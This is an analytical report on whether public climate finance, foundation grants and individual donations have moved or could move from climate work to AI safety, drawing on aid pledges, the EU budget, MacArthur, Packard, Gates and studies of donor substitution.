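Climate finance totals usually count the full value of loans, even though loans are meant to be repaid. The roughly $750 billion of public climate money in 2024 therefore overstates, probably by a lot, what governments could have given to another cause. Some of it is also investment by state-owned companies, and making a grant for AI safety would not help a power company generate electricity.

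### Aid and international climate pledges

In 2009, rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries limit climate change and adapt to it. Devex's *Donors raiding development aid to pay for climate, report warns* describes this as a promise of money on top of existing aid. Each government decides what to contribute, finds the money in its own budget and reports the amount, so the $100 billion was never held in a single fund.

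Many governments took their climate finance from their aid budgets. *Seeing Double* (Hattle and Nordbo, 2023), a report by the charity CARE, examined the climate finance that wealthy countries reported between 2011 and 2020. It found that 93% of this money came directly from development aid (CARE, *Double counted climate finance means poorest pay price*, 2023).

The 93% depends on a demanding definition of new money. Rich countries have a much older commitment to give 0.7% of their national income as aid, and CARE counted climate finance as new only if it came on top of that. For example, a country with a national income of $1 trillion would have a target of $7 billion. If it used to give $4 billion in aid and then added $1 billion for climate projects, its total of $5 billion would still be below the target. CARE would therefore count the whole $1 billion as taken from aid, even though the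 country's other aid hadn't fallen.

Most rich countries are in roughly this position. CARE's *Seeing Double* found that 16 of the countries it assessed never exceeded 0.7% in the ten years, and that only Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden always did. The 93% is therefore better evidence that countries broke a promise than that health and education programmes lost that much money. Another CARE estimate is more useful for judging those losses. Center for Global Development's *Why Is Climate Finance Such a Mess?* reports CARE's estimate that 52% of the climate finance from 23 rich countries had previously gone to development budgets.

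Governments have never agreed on what "new and additional" means, so both figures can be disputed. Nobody can observe what aid budgets would have been without the climate pledge, and some projects serve both climate and development goals, such as an irrigation system that helps farmers through droughts. Still, a large share of this climate finance, perhaps about half, probably displaced other aid.

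This is the best example of public money moving between causes on a large scale. It was easy because the same ministries usually ran both kinds of spending, often in the same countries, and could report a project under both headings. AI safety has much less in common with either. International rules count spending as aid only if its main aim is the welfare and economic development of poorer countries, and a research group in London or California that studies how to control AI systems would almost certainly not qualify. A minister who moved climate aid to that group would miss both the climate pledge and the aid target.

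In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, a reduction of around £6 billion a year, and use the money to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP. Britain pays for its international climate finance out of the aid budget, and had promised £11.6 billion of it over the five years to March 2026. Climate finance will probably shrink too, even though the cut didn't target it, because the aid budget is falling by two fifths.

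None of the £6 billion was for AI safety. Some may go to AI, since the government has also said it will spend at least a tenth of its military equipment budget on new technologies such as drones and AI-enabled weapons, but that spending is for military capability. Britain's government body for AI safety, the AI Security Institute, is part of the science and technology ministry, which funds it. Money to expand the institute would more naturally come from other science programmes than from climate aid.

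Britain is one of several donors cutting aid. In an analysis published on ReliefWeb, CARE estimated that direct government support for adaptation would reach only $12 billion in 2025, against a target of $40 billion, and could fall to $10 billion in 2026 because of aid cuts. CARE expected poorer countries to turn to development banks for loans instead. Moving money out of climate aid can therefore leave these countries needing other climate funding, which they have to repay.

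### The EU's climate target

The European Union aims to spend 30% of its 2021–2027 long-term budget and post-pandemic recovery fund on climate. This target is a share of overall spending, not a separate fund that a future agreement could release for other purposes.

Officials calculate the share by weighting each kind of spending in the budget at 100%, 40% or 0%, depending on how much it helps the climate. A wind farm might count in full, while €100 million for a project with a moderate climate benefit counts as €40 million. Recipients include farmers, railway builders and regional governments, who get the money mainly for farming, transport or regional development.

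If the EU dropped its climate spending target, all the recipients would still get their money, but officials would stop counting it as climate spending. To free any of it for AI safety, governments would have to cut a particular programme, such as farm payments, and deal with the people who depend on it. The weights used to count spending towards the target can also overstate how much goes to climate. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU had overstated its climate spending for 2014–2020 by at least €72 billion out of a reported €216 billion.

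In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028–2034. It would replace the 30% rule with a 35% target for climate and the environment together, or about €700 billion by the Commission's estimate. The higher target doesn't necessarily mean more money for climate, because it also covers areas such as biodiversity and pollution, which the old one didn't. The proposal also included a large fund to make European companies more competitive, with separate sections for clean industry and for digital technology, including AI. The Commission didn't propose moving climate money to AI safety.

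Any change would be slow. All member states have to agree on a long-term budget, and the European Parliament has to consent to it. The current budget, with its 30% rule, runs until the end of 2027. A government that wanted more European money for AI safety would probably find it easier to argue for a new line in the research programme than to oppose the climate target.

### Private investment

Private investors put about $900 billion into climate projects in 2024 because they expected to make a profit. A pension fund that buys part of a wind farm receives a share of its electricity income for 20 years or more, and uses that money to pay pensions. Most AI safety work produces nothing comparable to sell. A researcher who finds a better way to detect deception in AI models may publish it for anyone to use. If the fund's managers paid for that research with members' savings, they would probably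 breach their legal duty to the members.

There are a few exceptions. Goodfire, an American company that develops tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, has raised venture capital, and companies that test or secure AI systems can do the same. Governments could enlarge this market. Subsidies and rules helped make clean energy profitable, and a law requiring AI companies to pay for independent safety audits would give investors a reason to fund auditors. But those investors could take the money from anywhere in their portfolios, and there is no particular reason to think they would take it from climate investments.

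Venture capital, which buys stakes in young companies, is the private climate money most likely to switch to AI, because the same investors often consider both. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, tracks this investment in *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). EERA, an alliance of European energy research organisations, says in its summary of that report that energy start-ups face strong competition for venture capital, particularly from AI firms. Public spending on energy research and venture investment in energy start-ups both fell in 2025, according to *Energy innovation funding going through transition says IEA* (Latief, 2026).

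AI isn't the only reason venture investment in energy has been falling since 2022, and may not be the main one. The IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress* attributes the early decline mainly to higher interest rates and an uncertain economy. Investment in electric vehicles has also dropped sharply, which could have happened without an AI boom. Meanwhile, the combined share of energy venture capital going to carbon removal, critical minerals, geothermal energy, cleaner industry and nuclear power has risen from 5% ten years ago to over 30%. Some money that left electric vehicles may therefore have stayed in energy.

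It is also hard to say that any given dollar moved from energy to AI. Venture funds rarely sell a stake in a battery company to buy one in an AI company. They raise new money from their backers and now put more of it into AI. Without AI, some of that money would have gone to software or medicine, or would never have reached a venture fund.

Private investment in AI overwhelmingly funds capability. Investors back AI firms because they expect them to sell products, and most of the money goes on computing, engineers and attracting customers. The leading AI companies spend some of what they raise on safety research, so a small fraction of this investment probably reaches AI safety. But much more of it goes to building powerful systems, and someone worried about those systems could reasonably consider the overall effect a change for the worse.

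### A public funder that isn't tied to one cause

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) doesn't face most of these obstacles. Parliament created it in 2022 to fund ambitious research that other funders might consider too risky. Parliament didn't restrict it to one field, and ministers don't choose its programmes. It started with £800 million, which it gives out mostly as grants.

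ARIA funds both climate work and AI safety. It has allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which tries to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in settings such as power grids. One of its climate programmes, Forecasting Tipping Points, has £81 million to build an early warning system for abrupt changes, such as the collapse of ocean currents or the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Another, Exploring Climate Cooling, has about £57 million to study whether people could safely cool the Earth, for instance by making clouds brighter.

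ARIA could have spent its climate research money on AI safety without a new law or a broken international promise, but it doesn't seem to have moved any money this way. It hires programme directors, who usually come with their own idea and build a programme around it. Someone hoping for more AI safety funding from ARIA would probably do better to find another strong candidate for director than to argue that the climate programmes are less important.

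The amounts are also modest. The two climate programmes total about £138 million (roughly $180 million) over around five years. If ARIA had spent all of it on AI safety, the field would have gained about $36 million a year. That would have been a noticeable increase in 2024, but it is less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026.

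## Can foundations move from climate to AI safety, and have any done so?

Foundations control only a small part of climate funding, but theirs is the easiest part to redirect to AI safety. They already make grants, which many AI safety groups depend on, and they don't need to make a profit or win a vote in Congress. A tenth of the $6 billion or so that foundations gave to climate work in 2024 would have roughly doubled what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

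Since 2025, several foundations with climate programmes have started or expanded work on AI, and some large donors have pulled back from climate. But very little of the new AI money goes to AI safety, and no foundation seems to have closed a climate programme in order to fund it.

### What ties a foundation's money

A foundation has to follow the purposes in its charter and any instructions its donor attached to the money. Some foundations exist only for climate and the environment. Jeff Bezos set up the Bezos Earth Fund for climate and nature, so it could hardly take up AI safety unless he agreed to change its purpose. Many older foundations have far more freedom. John D. MacArthur left his trustees to decide what the MacArthur Foundation would support, and they have since funded work on subjects as different as nuclear weapons and local newspapers.

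American law also requires a private foundation to spend about 5% of its assets on charitable purposes each year. If a foundation close to this minimum ends a climate programme, it has to spend the money on another charitable purpose, whereas a government can keep what it saves. Money cut from a foundation's climate programme is therefore more likely to reach another cause than money cut from a government's, though it could be almost any cause.

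A foundation's board decides how to spend its money, within the limits of its charter. It usually divides the budget into programmes, often for a fixed term, and staff choose grants within them. The MacArthur Foundation works this way. A climate programme officer there who came to think that AI safety was more important couldn't send the climate budget to an AI research group without first persuading the president and the board to open a new programme, which might take money from a colleague's programme.

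Foundations also promise much of their money in advance, and leaving a field can be expensive. When MacArthur left nuclear security, it set aside $30 million over three years to help its grantees adjust, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. It is now leaving its main climate programme in a similar way. MacArthur Foundation's *More than $6 Million in Support of Climate Journalism* lists 15 three-year grants, worth $6.3 million in total, that the foundation made while preparing to close the programme. Some of the newsrooms that received them will still be spending the money after the programme closes.

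Staff who have spent ten years on electricity regulation know which climate groups are good, but they may have no idea whether a proposed method for detecting deception in AI models is worth funding. Most of the groups they support can't do AI safety work either. When MacArthur was planning its new programmes, its president, John Palfrey, wrote that they would probably require new expertise at the foundation and new grantees.

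A foundation can change direction most easily when a programme ends. The board has to decide what to do next anyway, the last grants are running out, and staff and grantees have had time to prepare. A foundation that left midway would have to break its commitments or wait for them to expire, and it would abandon groups that had planned around its support.

A new president can create a similar opening. The Ford Foundation, which has an endowment of about $18 billion, committed $1 billion in 2015 and another $1 billion in 2021 to flexible long-term grants for social justice groups. It decided not to offer another round after 2026, partly to give its incoming president, Heather Gerken, more freedom to shape its work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025).

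Gerken announced a much wider overhaul of the Ford Foundation in October 2026. Ford's programmes had included "Natural Resources and Climate Justice" and "Technology and Society". Seven new programmes will replace the old structure: democratic governance, inclusive economies, trustworthy information, public safety, gender equality, global cooperation and racial justice (Pollard, 2026, *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more weight behind democracy*). None is named after climate or AI. Ford will publish the details during 2027, so some climate and AI grants may survive under other headings. Gerken argues that protecting the climate depends on working elections and the rule of law.

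Foundations rarely offer a better opening for a new cause, and Ford chose democracy. Gerken is an expert on constitutional law and elections, and Ford was already one of the largest funders of democracy work in the United States. The change will be gradual. Ford expects to make about $700 million of grants in 2027, and three temporary units will manage existing grants while staff develop new ones. It hasn't said which of its more than 2,300 grantees will lose their funding.

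### MacArthur's climate and AI programmes

The MacArthur Foundation scheduled its Climate Solutions programme to end in 2026 and began a programme called AI Opportunity in 2025. At first sight, this makes it the foundation closest to a switch, but the details look much less like a transfer.

Climate Solutions itself began with a clear-out. When Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014, the foundation had 18 programmes. She concentrated its money on a few large, time-limited programmes called Big Bets, and by the time she left in 2019 the foundation was winding down 13 other areas of work. Inside Philanthropy gives the amounts it had awarded through the four Big Bets by about early 2024:

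| Programme | Planned end | Awarded | Organisations funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Challenges | 2023 | $130.2 million | 94 |
| On Nigeria | 2024 | $139.5 million | 124 |
| Criminal Justice | 2025 | $323.1 million | 127 |
| Climate Solutions | 2026 | $458.7 million | 138 |

The climate money averages about $50 million a year over the nine years from 2015. That makes Climate Solutions the largest of the four, and its end is a loss to climate groups unless something similar replaces it.

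MacArthur is very unlikely to have closed the programme to make room for AI, because it made the decision well before the current wave of interest in AI. Palfrey says that every Big Bet had a time limit from the start. Staff began discussing the end of the programme with grantees in 2021, and the foundation announced it publicly in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The foundation also set up a team in 2022 to look for new areas of work. The first new programme, Local News, started in 2024, followed by Native Self-Determination and AI Opportunity in 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* states that new work may be related to existing areas but "will not be a direct extension" of them, and that the board makes the final choice. The foundation doesn't pair any new programme with an old one. If they were paired by date, AI Opportunity would match Criminal Justice,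 which ended in 2025.

The MacArthur Foundation's AI Opportunity programme isn't an AI safety programme either. MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity* lists its subjects as AI, the economy and the workforce, with a focus on young people in Chicago; AI that communities help to shape; and ways for nonprofits to use AI. This is mostly work on AI and jobs, or AI for good causes. MacArthur Foundation's *Director, AI Opportunity*, a job notice, traces the programme to an older one called Technology in the Public Interest. The foundation was looking for a technologist to run AI Opportunity on a five-year contract and planned to hire more staff, so it wasn't simply reassigning its climate team.

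MacArthur doesn't seem to have published a total budget for AI Opportunity. The clearest figure for its recent AI giving is the $10 million of grants announced in February 2026 and listed in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each get $2 million. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth get $1 million each, and two other groups get $500,000 each. The work includes journalism about AI, research on its effects on workers, and data infrastructure for civil society groups. AI Now's project on national security and New America's on geopolitics come closest to AI safety, but neither is clearly about preventing a catastrophe.

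Comparing this $10 million with the $458.7 million for climate would be misleading, because the $10 million is a single round of grants and the climate figure covers about nine years of spending. The foundation also made the AI grants to support a wider coalition, and they may not all count towards AI Opportunity.

MacArthur also did not need to take the AI money from climate, because its total spending rose sharply. Palfrey (2026) reports in *Transparency for Accountability* that the foundation planned to spend $457 million in 2025 but spent about $647 million, and that its 2026 budget is $622 million. The increase over the 2025 plan was 19 times the AI grants. Palfrey says the increase was a response to federal funding cuts, so much of it presumably went to groups that had lost government money. Still, a foundation whose budget is growing this fast can start a new programme without closing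 an old one. Programmes would compete more directly if MacArthur later returned to the 5% minimum.

MacArthur may also keep funding climate work. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy that he was confident the foundation would still be in the field after 2026, with a different strategy. In his annual essay, *Overcoming Disruption by Reacting, Reexamining, and Reimagining the Future* (2026), he still writes about addressing the root causes of climate change. The concerns he raises there about AI are lost jobs, deepfakes, disinformation and plagiarism. MacArthur staff have also tried to find other funders for the groups whose grants it is ending. For example, they helped the Alliance for Tribal Clean Energy get a one-year grant of $1.5 million from a joint climate fund.

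MacArthur's nuclear programme, which also addressed a catastrophic risk, is a less encouraging precedent for AI safety. The foundation had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. An assessment published in 2021 found no clear path from its nuclear strategy to the intended results within the time available, and the foundation told grantees the same month that it was leaving the field. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association objected that people had worked since the 1960s to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, and that expecting a transformation in five or ten years can be unrealistic.

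A board that wants measurable results might have the same difficulty with AI safety, where success is largely the absence of disasters. Advocates could reply that AI is changing much faster than nuclear policy, and that research on today's AI systems produces results within months. But they would need to show a foundation like MacArthur intermediate goals, not just how bad a catastrophe would be.

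### Packard and the Humanity AI coalition

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large climate funder that helped found ClimateWorks, has given a little money to AI safety. It supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI risks. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists a 12-month grant of $300,000 in 2025 and another of $150,000 in 2026.

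Packard made both grants from outside its climate budget, the first as a "special initiative" and the second through the part of its Just Societies programme that deals with democracy, rights and governance. The grants show that a foundation can fund AI safety without giving up any climate work. They also suggest that AI safety fits most easily into a traditional foundation's governance work, because staff there already fund meetings, policy research and international agreements.

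The amounts are tiny, though. Packard's 2025 grant was about 0.05% of what philanthropists gave to AI safety that year, and it would have had to be about 18 times as large to reach 1%. The money may still be worth more than its size suggests because it comes from outside the field's usual funders.

Packard and MacArthur have both made a much larger commitment through Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that promised in October 2025 to give $500 million over five years. The other members include Ford, Mellon and Mozilla. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas of work: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The main condition of membership is to make grants in at least one of these areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million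 to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025).

A foundation in the coalition can meet its commitment by funding artists or schools and give nothing to AI safety. Even the security area is broader than it sounds, because the coalition's examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. Some of the $500 million will pass through a shared fund, and members will give the rest through their own programmes. They haven't published how much each will give, or how much will go to AI safety.

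Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $8 million from the shared fund for an initial group of grantees and $10 million for a later open call. Of the $8 million, $3 million pays for a project led by the research group Data & Society to give communities a say over AI, starting in public libraries. Ten other organisations get $500,000 each for work such as journalism, civil rights advocacy, and advice to colleges on using AI.

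Two of those ten could plausibly do some AI safety work with the money. Partnership on AI brings companies, academics and campaigners together to improve how people build and use AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations works on major US and global AI policy issues. Counting both grants in full as AI safety funding gives $1 million. The open call adds nothing, because Humanity AI (2026) limits it to education, labour and the economy, and the arts.

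On this generous count, a little over 5% of the $18 million might go to AI safety. At the same rate, the whole $500 million would provide about $5.6 million a year for AI safety, around 1% of what philanthropists gave the field in 2025. The true share of the shared fund is probably lower, since both organisations work on many other issues. The share could be different in members' own grants, but MacArthur's $10 million doesn't suggest that it is.

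Humanity AI's money also doesn't appear to come from climate programmes. The coalition describes its members as funders of the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. One grantee, AI Now, will use its $500,000 partly to study AI's effects on the climate. That may be the most natural way for a climate foundation to take an interest in AI, because data centres use a lot of electricity and a programme officer can fund work on that problem from the climate budget.

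### Bill Gates's withdrawal from climate grants

Gates moved much faster than any of these foundations. In March 2025 his climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, suddenly closed its policy programme in a broad shutdown of its grantmaking. Its investment arm, which buys stakes in clean-technology companies, continued. Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) describes Breakthrough Energy as the largest funder of policy work on energy innovation, so many groups lost support at once.

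MacArthur gave its climate grantees about five years' notice. Gates could act within weeks because he controlled the organisation and its money. Climate philanthropy is probably easiest to redirect when it is controlled by one living donor, who can change their mind without waiting for a programme to end.

The money seems to have gone to global health, or at least Gates's attention did. Trembath, whose think tank lost a grant for work on food and agriculture, thinks Gates closed the programme partly to replace American foreign aid. The Trump administration had just cancelled more than 80% of the programmes at the aid agency USAID. This is a grantee's impression of Gates's motives, and nobody has published accounts tracing the money from one use to the other. But it fits Gates's other giving and his public memo from October 2025, which argued that poverty and disease are the biggest problems.

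If Trembath is right, Gates returned to a cause he had funded for decades, through a foundation that already had the staff and partners to spend more. AI safety had no such advantage, even though Gates made his fortune in software. His philanthropy funds AI largely as a tool. In July 2025, for example, the Gates Foundation and other funders promised $1 billion over 15 years to develop AI for people such as public defenders, parole officers and social workers.

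Other climate donors replaced some of the funding Breakthrough Energy had provided. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs donate their money, granted $3.5 million in less than a month to set up the Innovation Initiative. The new group kept some of Breakthrough Energy's former staff working on energy innovation policy and coordinating other advocates. Founders Pledge also gave $600,000 in replacement funding through DEPLOY/US, an organisation that supports conservative climate groups.

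This didn't make up the loss to climate work as a whole, because the $4.1 million came from Founders Pledge's climate fund and would otherwise have gone to other climate projects eventually. The rescue reduced the damage by moving part of the loss from a network that Founders Pledge thought especially valuable to projects it thought less valuable. The same could happen if a large donor left climate for AI safety. The move would then harm the climate less than the size of the withdrawn gift suggests, provided that the remaining funders noticed the gap and could act quickly. The rescue didn't help Trembath's agriculture programme, which was outside the energy work that the Innovation Initiative set out to save.

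The Society of Environmental Journalists' *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* report, describes many well-known philanthropists besides Gates as backing away from climate giving. It doesn't identify where their money went. Michael Bloomberg announced $590 million of new environmental commitments in June 2026, slightly more than all philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2025. About $285 million of it is to speed up the shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy, and the rest is for work such as ocean conservation and reducing air pollution. Climate groups that lose one large donor sometimes gain money from another, so the departures don't prove that total climate philanthropy is shrinking.

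### Funders that already work in both fields

A funder with experience of both climate and AI safety would avoid several obstacles that MacArthur or Packard would face. It would already have staff who could judge AI safety projects and a board or donors who had accepted the cause. A few such funders exist, but they don't seem to be moving money between the two causes.

Founders Pledge, the clearest example, runs both a Climate Fund and a separate Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which works on nuclear war, pandemics and unsafe AI (*$178M Over Six Years*, 2026). The Climate Fund has received more than $178 million, including $60 million in 2026 from an anonymous donor who has made very large gifts for three years in a row.

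The donor gave that $60 million specifically to the Climate Fund, so Founders Pledge can't use it for AI safety. Its staff could try to interest the donor in the other fund before the next gift, but the donor would decide. Although the organisation works in both fields, most of its money is tied to one or the other. The Climate Fund also aims to spend each gift within a year, which leaves no large reserve to redirect later.

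Founders Pledge also shows that a funder can take neglectedness seriously and still stay in climate. Its climate team looks for work that other climate funders have overlooked. It estimates that, in late 2024, right-of-centre climate and clean energy groups in the United States together received about $30 million a year, less than a tenth of what some single left-of-centre groups received. It also notes that China produces nearly a third of the world's emissions but gets less than 6% of climate philanthropy. In 2025 the team put $22.8 million into conservative climate groups through DEPLOY/US, more than half of its grantmaking that year. A climate funder worried about crowded causes might well do the same, since that would be easier than learning a new field.

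Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, also funds both climate research and AI safety research. It gave about $10 million to AI safety research in 2025 and may double that in 2026. Most of its AI work has other aims, such as using AI to speed up science. Nothing suggests that the AI safety grants replaced climate research, and a foundation with wealth from the technology industry had its own reasons to be interested in AI.

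The evidence is thin and consists mainly of a few foundations' announcements, some press reports and one grantee's guess about Gates. Foundations rarely explain which programme a new grant displaced, and often there is no clear answer, because the money comes from a single endowment. American foundations list their grants in tax returns, but a grant made in early 2026 might not appear in one until late 2027.

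A climate foundation could therefore have made a small switch unnoticed, for example by letting a $500,000 grant lapse and quietly giving the money to an AI safety group. A large switch would be much harder to miss, because a foundation that gave AI safety $50 million in 2025 would have been one of the field's three largest funders, and the climate groups that lost the money would probably have complained publicly. So it is fairly safe to conclude that no major foundation had made a large switch by the end of 2025, but less safe to conclude this for 2026.

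MacArthur could still move money from climate to AI safety, since it plans further new programmes and Climate Solutions is only now ending. If its board gave AI safety all of the roughly $50 million a year that Climate Solutions has spent on average, that would be the largest known move of its kind by a foundation, but it would add less than 5% to what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit in 2026. A move of that size is unlikely, because the board has so far chosen a different kind of AI work and Palfrey expects some climate funding to continue. A smaller grant from a budget for governance or international security, like Packard's, is much easier to imagine and wouldn't take money from climate.

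## Do individual donors switch causes?

Individuals gave roughly $6–12 billion to climate work in 2024, more than ten times what all philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. They could move their donations to AI safety without anyone's permission, but donors don't seem to drop one cause for another very often. They are more likely to add a second cause or split a gift, and learning that a charity in a different cause does more good usually has little effect on them.

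Most of the evidence comes from disaster relief, health and children's charities. None of the studies below tests a move from climate to AI safety, so they are only indirect evidence of how climate donors might behave.

### Does a gift to one cause come out of another?

If a climate donor starts giving $100 a year to AI safety, the money could come from their climate giving, from their gifts to other charities, or from what they would have saved or spent on themselves. They have redirected climate money only in the first case. Economists often study whether new donations replace other giving by looking at disasters, which bring in a lot of donations at unpredictable times.

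*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) followed 107,559 British donors who gave through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation. Between 2009 and 2014 they made 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities. During that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella group of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals. Over the 20 weeks after an appeal began, gifts to the committee and its members were about 71% higher than usual. Gifts to all other charities rose by 10% in the first five weeks and then fell below their usual level, so the total over the 20 weeks was almost unchanged. The appeals seem to have led donors to make some of their other gifts earlier.

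Health charities were an exception, receiving about 5% less than usual over the 20 weeks. The study found no clear loss for environmental charities.

The overall result is less precise than it sounds. The other charities normally receive far more than the aid charities, so a fall of only 4.5% in gifts to them would have paid for the whole increase. The best estimate was a fall of 0.8%, nearly a fifth of that. Reinstein's *Are charities in competition?*, a review of this research, gives a standard error that implies the true change could plausibly be anything from a 4% fall to a 2.5% rise. A fair share of the disaster gifts might therefore have come from other charities, though not all of them did.

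Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used American tax records to study giving after 327 deadly tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. They compared about 27,000 postal areas and focused on people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. For each death, these people's total giving to charity rose by about $2.2 million, so they weren't only moving money between charities.

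This estimate is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about $4.3 million. But charities in the donors' own areas didn't appear to lose money, and an earlier version of Deryugina and Marx's paper ruled out losses of more than 16% of the extra giving. The tax records cover only households that itemise their deductions, which are about 30% of households but account for around 84% of individual giving.

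Charities that do similar work may compete more for donations. Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, ran a two-week Facebook video campaign for Save the Children in Germany in November 2017. They randomly chose which of 7,686 postal codes would see the videos, then tracked donations until the end of the year. Save the Children received about €129 per million inhabitants per day in postal codes that didn't see the campaign, and about €18 more in those that did.

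In the same places, online gifts to a group of 23 similar charities fell by €25 to €59 per million inhabitants per day, depending on the method. Taken literally, these estimates mean the other charities lost more than Save the Children gained, but the margins of error are very wide and only the larger estimate is even weakly significant. Adena and Hager also suggest that Save the Children's videos may have taken advertising space on Facebook from the other charities, in which case donors' budgets would not explain all of the loss.

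Laboratory experiments find more substitution than most field studies. *Substitution Between (and Motivations for) Charitable Contributions* (Reinstein, 2007) reports an experiment in which each extra dollar that people gave to one charity reduced their gifts to the others by 37 cents on average, and by 80 cents among people who kept giving to both charities. The effect was stronger when the charities had similar purposes, as UNICEF and CARE do.

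Reinstein's review also describes a study of collections at Mass. When churchgoers knew that a second collection was coming, it raised $7,695, but the first collection brought in $1,708 less. Each dollar raised by the second collection therefore took about 22 cents from the first.

Reinstein tentatively concludes that donors substitute most when requests come close together or when they can easily compare the charities. When more time passes between requests, the effect is often smaller, and some studies find none. Gee and Meer (2019), in *The Altruism Budget*, call the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for giving "decidedly mixed".

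AI safety groups do very different work from most climate charities and would usually ask for money at a different time. Most of what a climate donor gives to AI safety therefore probably won't come out of their climate giving, so AI safety could attract many climate donors without redirecting much climate money.

Money for a new cause may come from donors' political giving rather than their other charitable gifts. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues) found that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8%. These are percentages of different totals, so they don't show how many dollars moved. But they suggest that some people treat a charitable gift and a gift to a candidate as alternatives.

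### How households change their giving over time

Surveys that follow the same households over time come closer to showing whether people switch causes. *Does One Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (Reinstein, 2009) used three rounds of an American survey, with about 3,466 households in each. The survey asked how much each household had given to religion, health, education, people in need, combined funds such as United Way, and other causes.

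Households that gave a lot to one cause generally gave a lot to others too, presumably because some people are richer or more generous. Reinstein therefore compared each household's giving with its own average. In years when a household gave more than usual to health charities, it tended to give less than usual to charities that provide basic necessities. This pattern was stronger among households that had given more than $1,000 in 1998. But gifts to education and to combined funds tended to rise and fall together.

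A household switches causes when it stops giving to one and starts giving to another. Reinstein looked for switching between health and basic needs, and between education and combined funds. In each pair, households that changed whether they gave to each of the two causes were more likely to have started or stopped giving to both than to have swapped one for the other. This was true even of health and basic needs, where larger gifts to one went with smaller gifts to the other.

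Larger donors also tend to support several causes at once. Only about 15% of those in the survey gave to a single major category in a given year, and almost 60% gave to three or more. A climate donor who becomes interested in AI safety can therefore support both.

Almost no household behaved as if it had a fixed sum to divide between charities. Among households that gave in every survey year, the typical change in total giving between surveys was about a third of the household's average gift, and only 36 households gave exactly the same amount each time. People who pledge a fixed share of their income are more like a foundation with a set annual budget.

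The survey also has weaknesses, since it relied on people's memory of what they gave and placed environmental charities in an "other" category that Reinstein didn't break down.

### Why donors stay with a cause

Many gifts start with a personal connection. Deryugina and Marx found that people gave more after deadly tornadoes in their own state, but not clearly more after most tornadoes in other states, even at similar distances. News coverage may explain part of the difference, but people may also feel closer to those who live in the same state. A flood or wildfire can create a similar connection to climate change. AI safety charities mostly try to prevent disasters that haven't happened, so donors have fewer victims or places to feel attached to.

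Climate activism is also part of some people's identity. Someone who has marched against a coal mine, given up flying and made friends in a local climate group may see a climate donation as part of the same commitment. An argument that AI safety is more neglected doesn't replace that commitment.

Economists call the satisfaction people get from giving itself "warm glow." Scharf and colleagues use a model in which different charities produce different kinds of warm glow that can partly replace each other. If every charity produced the same kind, a donor who gave $100 to a new charity would have no reason to keep giving the old one its $100, and households clearly don't behave this way. In the model, a disaster appeal makes each pound given to disaster relief more satisfying, so donors give a larger share of their donations to disaster relief but also give more in total. Other charities lose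 money only if the drop in their share outweighs the increase in total giving.

On this model, how much climate giving would fall depends on how similar the two kinds of satisfaction are. A donor who supports climate work to protect future generations might get much the same satisfaction from AI safety, but one who gives because they love forests probably wouldn't.

People also seem to treat the choice of a cause as a matter of taste. *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (Berman, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) found that many people chose a less effective charity because they preferred its cause, even when they had information that made it easy to compare how much good different charities did. Participants relied much more on such information when they chose financial investments or allocated aid on behalf of an organisation. So they could use the information, but many didn't think they should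 base their own gifts on it.

According to a press release from NYU Stern, the business school where one of the researchers worked, people also use information about effectiveness when all the charities support the same cause. Evidence that one climate charity cuts more emissions per dollar than another might therefore persuade climate donors to change charities, but evidence that AI safety does more good than either might not persuade them to change causes.

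Pressing the comparison could backfire. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The “Warm Glow” of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*, Berman said that donors want to feel good and that "this comparison kills the moment." Several studies suggest that focusing on effectiveness can weaken people's emotional connection with a cause and reduce donations overall. A climate charity could then lose a donation without AI safety gaining one.

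### What happens when donors see a more effective charity?

Some ineffective giving does come from a lack of information. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* found in experiments that people who saw only one charity at a time gave more if its overheads (the share of its money spent on administration) were low. When people saw two charities together, they gave more to the one that achieved more per dollar, even if its overheads were high. A figure such as lives saved per $1,000 is hard to judge without something to compare it with.

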